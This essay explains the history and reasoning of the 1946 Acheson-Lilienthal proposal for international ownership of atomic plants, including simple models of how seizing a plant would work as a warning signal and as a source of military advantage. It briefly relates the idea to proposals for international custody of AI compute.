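# International custody of dangerous facilities: the 1946 atomic plan and proposals for AI compute

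## The problem the 1946 proposal was meant to solve

Under international custody, a dangerous facility is owned or physically controlled by a body answerable to several states, not by the state where it stands. The fullest early statement of the idea was *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, by five consultants to the US State Department (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It proposed that an international authority own every plant able to make the explosive for an atomic bomb, and that it spread those plants over many countries. The consultants did not expect the authority to be able to defend a plant against the host country's army. But everyone would see a seizure, which the report said would be "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal". Other countries would have similar plants, and the government that seized one would still need, by the consultants' estimate, a year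 or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

*International custody* covers both ownership and physical control of a facility, wherever it stands. The *host* is the state on whose territory the facility stands. *Seizure* is the host taking control of the facility by force or decree. *Reconstitution* is a state rebuilding a weapon or capability that it has given up or agreed not to have. Reconstitution is the problem behind the whole scheme, because governments can dismantle bombs and sign a treaty against them, but the knowledge and industry needed to make them remain. A state that means to break such a treaty can build a new plant in secret or take over an existing one. Custody deals mainly with existing plants. It cannot stop a determined host from seizing one, but the consultants relied on it to make the seizure obvious and give other states time to act.

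### Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them

An atomic bomb needs a material whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so that the splitting (fission) spreads through the material as a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called it the key to every foreseeable use of atomic energy. Thorium, another heavy metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start with, so making any atomic bomb required mined uranium.

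Mined uranium must be processed before it can be used in a bomb. A bomb needs uranium-235, an isotope (a variant of the element whose atoms differ slightly in weight) that makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. It behaves chemically almost exactly like the rest, so a plant has to sort the atoms repeatedly by their small difference in weight, on an enormous scale. Reactors make the other bomb material, plutonium, from uranium fuel. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium from the fuel, which is by then intensely radioactive.

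During the war the United States pursued both enriched uranium and plutonium in the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build the bomb. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how the work was divided among three sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, by three methods in parallel. Hanford, Washington, had the large reactors and separation plants for plutonium. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapons and built them from the material the other two sites shipped. Production was slow, and there was not enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945. Los Alamos tested a plutonium device on 16 July. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

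The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts $1.19 billion of that at Oak Ridge, $390 million at Hanford and $74 million at Los Alamos. Using the same table, the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80 percent of the money went on plants for making the bomb material and 4 percent on Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of the total paid for building and equipping sites, and the rest for running them. Wellerstein makes the same point about wartime Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but whose government never reached industrial production. A country could know most of what there was to know about the bomb and still be years away from having one because it had no plants.

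These facts made custody plausible. Whoever controlled the few places able to turn uranium into bomb material controlled the slowest and most expensive step, and those places were too big to move and hard to disguise. How hard is debatable, since the Manhattan Project stayed largely secret even though it involved hundreds of thousands of workers, most of whom did not know what their work was for, and Oak Ridge alone grew to about 75,000 people. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumed a time of peace in which an international agency's geologists and engineers could travel, and any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the agency's hands would be illegal. Inspectors would then have to find a plant but not prove what its owner intended. Under those conditions, the report concluded, the whole effort from mine to bomb "should be impossible to hide". That claim rested on a judgement about the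 scale of the work, because nobody had yet tried to hide such an effort from an agency of that kind.

### From monopoly to a committee

At the end of 1945 only the United States had plants that made material for atomic bombs, and its government did not count on remaining alone. On 15 November President Truman issued a joint statement with Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, whose countries had taken part in the wartime work. The three leaders acknowledged that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapons and that no single nation could have a monopoly of them (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same, but held back the industrial methods until the world had enforceable safeguards, because the methods for peaceful and military uses were largely identical. They asked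 the United Nations to set up a commission to propose such safeguards, while conceding that no system of safeguards would by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression.

Many Americans doubted that the monopoly would be short. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the prediction of a short monopoly the most controversial of the declaration's claims. Doubters argued that the bomb had taken so much knowledge and experience, and such advanced industry, that other countries could not repeat the work. The report answered that competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings, that every country wanted the same industry for its own prosperity, and that other governments had an overwhelming incentive to try. It added that the United States, historically reluctant to strike first, would be at a disadvantage once several states held a weapon suited to surprise, so its present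 advantage could become a weakness. The forecast of a short monopoly proved correct in 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own device.

The Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945. According to the U.S. Department of State's record of the talks, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, associated his delegation with the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, credits the Soviet side with one change, which made the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the great powers had a veto. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting (United Nations, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*, 1946). Under the resolution, the commission was to make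 proposals for exchanging basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting states that complied "by way of inspection and other means".

The American government had no plan to bring to the UN commission. On 7 January, before the Assembly voted to create the commission, Secretary of State James F. Byrnes had appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members were Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime scientific research; James B. Conant, the president of Harvard; General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project; and John J. McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them only to study the controls and safeguards needed "to protect this Government" during the talks. According to Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the members decided at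 their first meeting, on 14 January, that nobody could judge safeguards apart from a plan, and that the UN commission would expect the American representative to provide one. They therefore chose a board of consultants who could give the matter most of their time.

The five consultants met on 23 January. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity across several southern states. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, who had also been active in the United Nations' relief administration; Charles Allen Thomas, vice president and technical director of the chemical firm Monsanto; and Harry Winne, vice president for engineering policy at General Electric, who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The board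 had more experience of running large enterprises than of diplomacy, which may help explain why it proposed an enterprise. The report became famous as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, but Byrnes, in his foreword, called it mainly the work of the consultants.

The consultants worked for more than seven weeks. General Groves and his contractors opened Oak Ridge and Los Alamos to them, they questioned scientists, industrial experts and geologists, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. By their own account in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they began far apart and discouraged, and expected only to list some alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month they agreed on the essentials of one plan. They believed that others who studied the facts as closely would reach a similar agreement. That was a lot to infer from the experience of five Americans with unlimited access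 to American secrets. The consultants also noted that security had kept some of the facts out of the published text, and that they had not tried to settle the questions that would arise in winning over other governments.

Acheson's committee saw a draft in early March, and its discussions with the board led to additions and changes. The finished report is dated 16 March, and Acheson sent it to Byrnes the next day. The State Department published it late that month as a basis for public discussion, and Byrnes made clear that it was not a statement of policy. Truman also chose Bernard Baruch that month to represent the United States on the UNAEC, and in June Baruch presented his altered version of the report, the Baruch Plan, to other governments.

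### The Atomic Development Authority in outline

The consultants called the proposed international owner the Atomic Development Authority (ADA). It was to be a United Nations agency with its own charter and a staff drawn from many countries. Its name reflects their conviction that a body that built and ran plants would provide more security than one that only inspected them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classes an activity as dangerous if it offers a solution, as it stands or with subtle alteration, to one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning them into weapons. Only the ADA would do dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would build and operate the reactors and separation plants, including those at Hanford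 and Oak Ridge. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any discovery that made a safe activity dangerous.

States and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. A government that wanted a small reactor for research or for making radioactive materials would submit the design to the ADA and lease the fuel, which would remain the ADA's property. The fuel would be denatured, meaning mixed with another isotope that makes it harder to use in a bomb. Within a few years the ADA would license power stations on the same terms. Their fuel, however, had to come from the ADA's own production plants, which would generate power as a by-product. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a licensed station required about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant, so about half of all atomic power would remain in international hands. A country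 hosting one of the ADA's plants could still take over the electricity at the plant's output and decide how to distribute it. Radioactive tracers for medicine and science needed no safety restrictions, and universities and firms could do research on anything except explosives. The consultants rejected a monopoly over the whole field because it would cause resentment and eventually lose the scheme the support on which its security depended. They admitted that the line between safe and dangerous was not sharp and would move, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes the ADA responsible for continually re-examining it.

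### Why the idea has come back with AI

Several recent proposals would apply custody, or some form of mutual inspection, to the data centres used for artificial intelligence. Developers make an AI model by *training* it: a computer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model performs well on a vast body of examples. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, or *compute*, can run the model. Most compute comes from specialised *chips*, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel and are installed by the thousand in data centres. The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a stock of them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same performance. The similarity to 1946 lies in the chips,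 which are expensive, come from few makers and, in the quantities that the largest training runs need, fill big buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The weights have no good counterpart among the materials of 1946, because they are a computer file. A host that seized a data centre might find the weights there ready to run, and could copy them.

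## Why the report chose ownership over inspection

In 1946 most people who thought seriously about controlling the bomb started from inspection. Governments would promise not to make atomic weapons but keep their own mines and plants, and international inspectors would check on them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, describes how its consultants also started there, studied such a system in some detail, and unanimously rejected it. They still thought inspection was a vital part of any control system, but they rejected it as the only check on states that went on producing uranium-235 and plutonium for themselves.

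### The case against inspecting national plants

A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations makes the same plutonium that goes into bombs, and much of the work from the mine onward is the same for both uses. An inspector therefore learns little from finding a plant in operation, because the treaty allows it to operate. He has to find out where the product goes and what the owner intends to do with it later. He has only the government's word about those intentions, and the consultants thought that word could not be relied on when the weapon was so well suited to surprise attack.

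The consultants drew on a technical committee, set up by the Manhattan Project and chaired by Manson Benedict, to see what thorough inspection would take. They concluded from its work that every stage on every route from ore to weapon needed some control, and that outsiders could not check any single stage reliably enough to do without controls on the others. The controlling body would also have to do its own research and know as much about a plant as the people who ran it. An agency that only inspected could not keep its knowledge current, and a state that meant to cheat would hide the discovery that made cheating possible. The consultants gave the example of the separation plants at Oak Ridge, which were huge and used a great deal of power. They wrote that such plants would quite probably always be like that, but that no law of nature required it. Engineers later developed the gas centrifuge,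 which enriches uranium in much smaller buildings with a fraction of the electricity, so inspectors trained to look for another Oak Ridge would have been looking for the wrong kind of plant.

Thorough inspection would also need many people. One type of plant separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The consultants cited an estimate that if a state ran such a plant, it would take 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of preventing diversion. The inspectors would question people of every rank as well as read the meters, and they would have to track where scientists, technicians and probably students were working. Companies would lose some of their secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also expected quarrels in which officials obstructed, threatened or bribed inspectors, or were accused of it. Foreign ministries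 might get used to constant challenges to their country's good faith, but inspection would bring those challenges to ordinary citizens at work.

The consultants thought few able people would want to work as inspectors. They called the motive the job offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and compared the likely recruits with the squads that had enforced the American ban on alcohol. Airlines, by contrast, attracted young people because air transport was growing. The consultants gave no evidence on recruitment beyond these comparisons, though three of the five were company executives and knew something about hiring engineers.

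The consultants thought national rivalry was a more serious problem than any of the practical ones. States that owned their own plants would compete for ore and skill, and each would want a reserve in case of war. A government that feared another was cheating would have a reason to start secret work of its own. The consultants thought the forces behind competition for uranium were far more powerful than those behind the existing rivalry over oil. They already had an example in the Combined Development Trust, which Roosevelt and Churchill had set up in June 1944. Its main function, according to an editors' note to a memorandum by Lilienthal, was to secure uranium and thorium in countries outside the control of the United States, Britain and most of the Commonwealth. Inspection would leave this competition lawful. International ownership would end the lawful part of it, but it could not remove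 the other reasons that states had to fear one another.

Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered little hope. But two of its members, Conant and Groves, thought the draft played down the need for inspection too much, and Conant considered it vital that inspectors could go wherever they needed to. Lilienthal readily made changes to address their objections, but the finished report remained negative about inspection. The Soviet government later took nearly the opposite position to the consultants', accepting periodic inspection of national plants but refusing international ownership.

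### When the act itself is the violation

The consultants proposed taking away the legal right of states and their citizens to do anything dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* illustrates the effect with a uranium mine. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, opening a mine proves nothing, and inspectors must follow the ore to find out what it is for. If only the ADA may mine it, a mine opened by anyone else is an immediate "red light", even without evidence that the ore will go into a bomb and even if the owner says he wants it for medicine or electricity. The same applies to building a plutonium reactor. The consultants thought the clearest sign would be interference with one of the ADA's own plants.

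An example with invented figures shows how much difference this makes to the strength of the evidence. Suppose that 2 percent of the states under a control treaty are cheating, so that out of 1,000 cases 20 are cheating and 980 are honest. Under an inspection system, inspectors look for anomalies, such as uranium missing from a plant's accounts. Clerks make mistakes and gauges drift, so an anomaly turns up in 5 percent of the honest cases, or 49, as well as in 50 percent of the cheating cases, or 10. Only 10 of the 59 anomalies, about 17 percent, then come from cheating, so a government that made an accusation every time would be wrong about five times in six.

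Now suppose that an international authority owns the plant and the host takes it over by force. Every cheating host does so, and 0.1 percent of honest ones do, which is about one in the 980. Out of 21 takeovers about 20 are the work of cheats, and the probability of cheating is about 95 percent. The general formula, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is

P = pc / (pc + (1 − p)h)

where p is the probability of cheating before the event, c is the share of cheating cases in which the event occurs, and h is the share of honest cases in which it occurs. The ratio of c to h does most of the work. It is 10 for the anomaly and 1,000 for the takeover.

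Inspectors could in principle gather evidence as strong as a takeover, since each anomaly multiplies the odds of cheating by ten and three would be as damning as one takeover. That holds only if the anomalies are independent, and a single faulty gauge can produce all three. Collecting them also takes months, during which a cheat can keep working. A takeover, in turn, is strong evidence only if honest hosts almost never seize a plant. A government might send troops into a plant during a riot, a strike or an accident. If that happened in 1 percent of honest cases instead of 0.1 percent, the probability of cheating after a takeover would fall from 95 to about 67 percent. The value of a takeover as a signal therefore depends on rules, agreed in advance, about what a host may do at a plant in an emergency.

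The consultants did no such arithmetic, but they considered what they called the psychological factors in public opinion and asked for danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid". A dispute over a plant's accounts would be none of these, and few parliaments would vote for strong measures on a probability of 17 percent.

Ownership would also make it easier to watch the legal plants. An inspector has to work with a plant as it was built, but the ADA would design its own, and could choose a separation process, layout or accounting system because it made theft easy to spot. It might leave a uranium deposit unmined because the output would be hard to audit. It would employ both the engineers who developed the plants and the people who checked them, and often these would be the same people. The consultants thought that a specialist who came to a national reactor to give technical advice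 would find out more than one who came only to inspect. All this assumed that the ADA's staff, recruited from many countries, would be loyal to the ADA.

### Where the line fell, and who could redraw it

An act can prove a violation only if everyone knows beforehand which acts are forbidden. The consultants classified activities by what they could physically contribute to a bomb, regardless of the purpose their owners declared. The three kinds of dangerous work ranged from supplying ore to building weapons, and each counted by itself, even though none yields a bomb without the other two. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous even in a country with no enrichment plant, and so did a bomb laboratory with no plutonium.

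An activity was safe if, with a little supervision, it could not help to make a weapon, whatever the operator intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classes a reactor or similar installation as safe if its material was denatured, if there was too little of it for a bomb, and if the installation did not itself make bomb material in quantity. With some supervision, an installation might also pass if its material was either denatured or small in amount. Large amounts of material that was not denatured were always dangerous. The licensed power stations would pass because of their design as well as their fuel. They would have no provision for inserting uranium or thorium, from which a reactor can make new bomb material, and builders would fix the iron or lead parts in place so that an operator could not swap them for either metal. Much of the safe category depended on denaturing, and the 1946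 *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, which record Commonwealth leaders discussing the plan, note that scientific opinion appeared sceptical about denaturing.

The consultants expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to move as the science advanced. Someone might find a way to make an effective bomb from denatured material, or to separate uranium in a small plant. Other elements might one day serve as well as uranium, though they thought this unlikely. They judged that nobody would be able to maintain fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, on earth in the foreseeable future. Only six years later, in 1952, the United States exploded a device that used fusion on a large scale. The device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it. Activities once thought dangerous might also turn out to be safe. The consultants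 wanted a scheme that would hold for a decade or two and could adapt after that.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left open who could redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities. The charter would list the clear cases on each side. For doubtful cases and later changes, the report names three possibilities: approval by individual states, a decision by a United Nations body such as the Security Council, or administrative action by the ADA itself. If every state had to agree, a government that was profiting from a new loophole could keep it open. If the ADA decided alone, it could outlaw a plant that a state had built lawfully and at great expense. The consultants asked how safe activities might "be withdrawn if new discoveries show them to be dangerous", but they did not solve the problem. During such a dispute, a government that kept its plant running could argue that it was within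 its rights, and others would again have to judge its intentions. Running a plant would therefore be a clear warning sign only if the activity had been classed as dangerous from the start.

### Secret plants and the control of uranium

Everyone can see a seizure because everyone knows where the plant is. But a state could leave the ADA's plant on its territory untouched and build another in secret. In the invented example, every cheat seizes a plant. If half of them worked in secret instead, a seizure would still raise the probability of cheating from 2 percent to about 91 percent, but the absence of one would lower it only to about 1 percent.

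The consultants claimed that nobody could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb while their plan was working. They acknowledged that without special measures a state might conceal even an effort that large. Of these measures, they relied most on control of the ore. Every bomb began with mined uranium, so a secret programme had to start with either a secret source of it or theft from a lawful one. The plan put thorium under the same control so that a leak in the control of uranium would do less harm.

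Besides holding the deposits and running the mines and refineries, the ADA would keep the stocks, sell by-products such as vanadium and radium, and supply the small amounts of uranium and thorium that industry already used. All lawful uranium would then appear in one set of accounts, and any uranium outside them would be illegal. The consultants preferred this to inspected national mines because they thought it far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to find out whether a lawful one is breaking the rules.

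The ADA would still have to find mines that states hid. Its geologists would survey the world continuously, which required access to every country. From the geology of the time, the consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only under very special conditions, so the regions to search were limited and would shrink as surveyors ruled some out. The ADA would keep the right to return to a region if new knowledge justified it. It would also study how to extract uranium from poor sources, so that it would know when previously worthless rock became useful.

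Other signs would come from the ADA's ordinary business. Separation plants used so much electricity that the ADA, which would produce power and license power stations, would have a chance of noticing where large amounts were going. Its fuel leases would give its engineers the right to enter licensed reactors. If the ADA suspected a place it had no right to enter, the consultants suggested that it take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to let the ADA in. They admitted that this raised many questions, and they did not say what would happen if the state refused.

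The Acheson–Lilienthal report expressed the hope that no other large-scale inspection would be necessary once the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) controlled the raw materials. It argued that the sooner the ADA controlled the ore, the better the chance of avoiding the more burdensome kinds of inspection. Any ore that a state had mined and hidden before the ADA took control would never appear in its accounts, and a secret plant could run on that ore without anyone opening an illegal mine.

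### The dispute over owning the mines

The proposal to own the mines met resistance before the Americans presented it abroad. Searls, the mining engineer on Baruch's staff, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium in the way the consultants proposed. Mining companies sought Baruch out to argue the same. One executive told him that an international administration would upset wages and create tremendous difficulties for managers, who would have to run a multinational workforce. Hancock, another of Baruch's advisers, said that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also argued that a country that mined uranium as a by-product of another mineral important to its economy would never hand over its mines.

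The critics proposed to leave the mines with their owners, under regulation by the ADA or with strict inspection and accounting where the uranium was separated from the ore. Outside geologists and metallurgists also believed that effective control by inspection was possible, according to a July 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of digitised newspapers. The weak point, according to the same report, was that any country could easily keep a new discovery of ore secret, whatever it had promised.

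On the weak point, the consultants argued that an organisation that surveyed and mined uranium all over the world would know more about where to find it than any inspection force could, and that any other mine that was discovered would automatically be illegal. They had a weaker answer to the complaint about property. They accepted that states and companies would need compensation, and that someone would have to decide which mines to work when the world did not need the output of all of them, but they trusted negotiators to find practical solutions. Acheson replied to Hancock that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and they did not settle the question.

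Baruch largely sided with the mining men. His proposal used the word "dominion" for the ADA's control over raw materials, which was vaguer than ownership, and let the form of control vary with the conditions of each deposit. The Americans still wanted the ADA to own the uranium and thorium once miners had produced them. The UNAEC's first report, of December 1946, also did not make international ownership of mines mandatory, and it applied controls from the moment the ore left the ground. This was easier for mining countries to accept, but it gave up the consultants' simplest warning sign. Where a state may lawfully mine uranium, the existence of a mine is no longer a warning in itself, and somebody has to check whether its owner has declared all the ore.

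The geology was also less favorable than the consultants had hoped. In the years after the negotiations, prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. These discoveries weakened the case for the ADA's surveys as much as the case for inspected national mines, because both depended on knowing where to look.

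## Placing the plants so that a seizure gains no lead

Even if the ADA found every hidden mine, states with armies could still seize the plants on their territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore called for a *strategic balance*, a distribution of plants and stockpiles among countries intended to leave no state better off for seizing those on its soil. The consultants thought the charter itself would probably have to contain a systematic plan for the locations of reactors of every type, separation plants, refineries and stocks of material. The ADA's managers could then not simply build wherever costs were lowest or a government pressed hardest.

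Besides guarding against seizure by a single host country, the consultants wanted some protection in case the United Nations, then a few months old, or the ADA collapsed, wholly or in part. After a collapse, each plant would in practice belong to the country around it, so the siting plan would already have determined which countries could make bombs.

### What the charter would fix and what the host would decide

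As long as every such plant was in the United States, other governments could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants wrote that countries that feared the United States would feel safer only as the ADA set up similar plants inside their borders. That meant helping to build plutonium reactors and separation plants in the countries most likely to become enemies.

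The consultants thought that a UN guard at the plants might be desirable, but that against the host's army it could be "little more than a token". Guards might make a seizure harder to disguise, since the host would have to disarm or expel them. The consultants relied instead on the similar plants and stocks in other countries. In their chapter on the transition, they wrote that a seizure would leave those countries able to act "either alone or in concert", and that the United States would have time to prepare for atomic war if it took over the plants available to it (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Other countries would therefore respond to one seizure by seizing plants themselves, and the ADA would fall apart just when its siting plan began to matter.

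The balance conflicted with the usual reasons for choosing a plant's location. The ADA's production reactors would also generate power, so an engineer would want them near cities or factories short of power. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants had earlier asked how the ADA could deliver power and heat to the areas that most needed them and still leave no country afraid of another's plants. They decided that strategy had to come first. If demand for power decided the locations, the plants would probably collect in the industrial countries, which were also the best equipped to exploit a seizure. Putting strategy first meant that a country with plenty of coal and rivers might get a production plant it hardly needed, while a country short of power went without one.

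A country allotted a plant under the siting plan could choose the site within its borders to suit its own economic and social needs. The host would also distribute the plant's electricity, or the ADA might deliver steam instead and leave generating and distributing electricity to national or private operators. The consultants expected trouble over the price of this energy and wanted the charter to set basic rules for it. They did not discuss the military effects of the host's choice of site. Other countries would find it harder to bomb a seized plant deep in the interior than one near a coast or frontier, so two hosts with identical plants might not be equally vulnerable to attack.

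The consultants believed that denatured fuel made the licensed power stations safe, so the stations could be placed on economic grounds. They suggested that interested countries might bid for them. A country with cheap coal, oil or water power would offer little, while one whose energy sources were few or expensive would offer more, though less than its alternatives would cost.

The consultants also made small stocks a condition of the balance, because a host that seized a large store of pure plutonium could start building bombs without waiting for a reactor to make any. The ADA was to hold as little bomb material as sensible economics and engineering allowed, and to keep it denatured or in low concentrations as far as practicable. The plants were also to be designed to prevent any large build-up of material that a state could quickly turn into explosives.

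### How long a lead would last

The consultants did not say how equal the distribution had to be. A simple model, which is not theirs and uses invented numbers, shows how much a seizing state's lead depends on its share of capacity. Let s be that state's share of the world's capacity to make bomb material, and let d be the number of days before the other hosts take over the plants on their own soil and start making bomb material too. One unit of material is the amount all the plants together can make in a day.

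Until day d only the seizing state makes material for bombs, at s units a day, so its lead grows to s × d. From day d the others make 1 − s units a day. The lead on any later day t is

st − (1 − s)(t − d)

and it falls to zero on day

t = (1 − s)d / (1 − 2s)

If a host with a fifth of world capacity seizes the plants on its territory and the others need 30 days to react, its lead peaks on day 30 at six days of world output. From then on the others produce 80% of world output and the host 20%, so the lead shrinks by 0.6 days of output each day and is gone by day 40. The results for larger shares, with the same 30-day delay, are as follows.

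| Share of capacity seized | Largest lead, in days of world output | Day on which the lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 | 40 |
| 40 percent | 12 | 90 |
| 50 percent | 15 | never |

Doubling a host's share from 20 to 40 percent doubles the largest lead and lengthens the time the others need to catch up from 10 days to 60. That time rises steeply as the share approaches one half, because the others then have little more capacity than the host. For the lead to end within twice the delay, no host can hold more than a third of the total. Halving the delay halves both the size of the lead and its length.

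The model also shows why small stocks mattered. Suppose the ADA has stored 20 days of world output, spread in the same proportions as the plants. The host with a fifth of the plants and stocks takes its share of the store on the first day, and its largest lead rises from six units to ten. The other states eliminate the lead as soon as they take over their own stores, which hold 16 units. Stocks therefore make the lead shorter if the other states act, but larger until they do.

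The model is highly simplified. It treats a kilogram of plutonium and a kilogram of uranium-235 as interchangeable, although a bomb needs different amounts of each. It assumes that every country can run its plants at full output and get enough uranium to do so. It also leaves out the possibility of other states bombing the seized plant, which could end the lead at any time.

### A world of two blocs

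The table's last row covers the case where two hostile alliances each hold half the plants. The bloc that seizes its half first gains a lead of 15 days of world output, or 30 days of its own production, and keeps it as long as both sides work at full capacity. If the shares are unequal, only the larger bloc can overtake the other, so no division of plants between two blocs lets both catch up after the other moves first. The consultants' promise that a seizure need not put others at a disadvantage therefore holds best when many hosts decide separately.

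The lead also matters less with time. With equal shares and a delay of 30 days, the first bloc has twice as much material as the second on day 60, but only about 9 percent more on day 360. If the consultants were right that a seizing state would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, the lead remaining by then might not be worth the risk of a seizure.

If a few bombs were enough to decide a war, the side that first had material for them could still gain a decisive lead, even if the other side later matched its tonnage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wrote in a memorandum circulated on 24 January 1946 that relatively few bombs could kill millions of people and destroy much of a country's critical industry. In that case, two blocs with equal plants would each need to respond quickly to a seizure by the other, which in practice means having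 crews and orders ready to take over the ADA's plants at once. Such preparations would look to the other side very much like preparations for a seizure.

Neutral hosts would help only if they were willing to act. Suppose that each bloc has 40 percent of the plants and neutral countries have 20 percent. If the neutrals join the bloc that did not move first, the lead ends on day 90, as in the table. If they leave their plants alone, the two blocs have equal capacity and the lead never ends. If r is the share of capacity that responds, and r is larger than s, the lead ends on day rd / (r − s). A siting plan can fix where the plants are, but r also depends on which hosts choose to respond.

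### Siting and quotas at the United Nations

The American proposals to the UNAEC in 1946 still called for the ADA's property to be located strategically, and the Commission took up the subject in its own reports. In its *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), the entries for the geographical dispersal of stocks and plants and for the seizure of installations both refer to the same page of the scientific committee's 1946 findings. In its second report, of September 1947, the Commission listed the principles for locating dangerous activities and stockpiles among the main subjects on which it wanted specific proposals. Its proposals on nuclear fuel then covered the type and location of dangerous plants, guards, and seizure.

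Quotas took up much more of the 1947 report than strategic distribution did. A national quota fixes a country's share of something, such as the ore mined from its deposits or the fuel it receives. The index lists quotas for ore on more than a dozen pages of the report, including the proposals on mining, and quotas for nuclear fuel in the committee's debates. It places "strategic distribution" under the heading on the stockpiling, production and distribution of nuclear fuel, which covers both quotas and seizure. There was good reason to connect quotas with seizure, because governments can check an agreed table of shares, whereas a promise to spread the plants fairly would invite a dispute every time the ADA built one.

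The Soviet government, by contrast, argued that a quota system dividing raw materials and atomic fuel equitably among countries would make international ownership unnecessary. States would keep their own plants and stay within their quotas. Equal quotas might produce equal capacity if every state complied, but a government could exceed its quota in its own plant without seizing anything, and other states would again have to rely on inspectors.

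The Commission adopted the 1947 report with the Soviet Union voting against it and Poland abstaining, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). The *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) mentions quotas in a summary of the majority's plan that the French delegation circulated, and in statements by Canada, China, France and Britain on the Soviet proposals. In that report the Commission reported an impasse and said that it could not prepare a draft treaty. It sent the report to the Security Council on 26 May, according to the State Department. Almost two years of work had produced no charter, so governments never had to agree on a list of hosts or on how much capacity each would get, which would have been the hardest part of the siting plan to negotiate.

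### Objections to spreading the plants

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a related proposal before the consultants had a plan. Their memorandum, which appeared the day after the board first met, considered putting a pool of atomic bombs under the Security Council and forbidding all others. The Council had no territory of its own on which to keep the pool, and the Chiefs thought it impracticable to get agreement on a single country as custodian. If several countries divided the bombs among themselves, each would have "ready-made surprise weapons". The Chiefs thought it might be worth exploring whether the United States could serve as trustee of the bomb for an interim period, but they doubted that the Soviet Union would agree.

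This objection is much stronger against bombs than against plants. A host could use a seized bomb before anyone else had time to act, but after seizing a plant it would still have to make the material and build the weapon. The consultants could not openly answer a top-secret paper, but their insistence on small stocks, denatured where possible, partly meets the Chiefs' point because it would leave as little ready-made material as possible for a host to seize.

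In the same memorandum, the Chiefs warned that producing atomic energy even for industry would put a country within a short step of making bombs. They estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives if the most capable countries helped it to get and use the special equipment, and fifteen to twenty years if they did not. A country that hosted an ADA plant would already have the equipment, and some of its citizens would learn to run it by working there. If that country later seized the plant, the consultants' estimate of a year or more would apply, rather than the Chiefs' much longer one.

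The consultants did not expect the American monopoly to last, and in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they accepted that international control would probably end it sooner. They thought skilled groups would form gradually in other countries, at a rate the charter could control. The Soviet bomb of 1949 supports their view that the monopoly would not last, since Soviet engineers built it without an ADA plant, though with the help of spies. The Chiefs' longer estimate was therefore much too long for the strongest rival, and the plants would have given away less than the Chiefs feared. Their objection is stronger for countries with little industry, some of which might never have built such a plant themselves.

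The balance needs skilled people in every host, so keeping the hosts' own engineers out of the plants would not solve the problem. A country that cannot run its plant without foreign staff gains little from seizing it, but also cannot respond to a seizure elsewhere. In the model, keeping skills scarce raises d for every state that has to respond and favours any state that has trained its people in secret.

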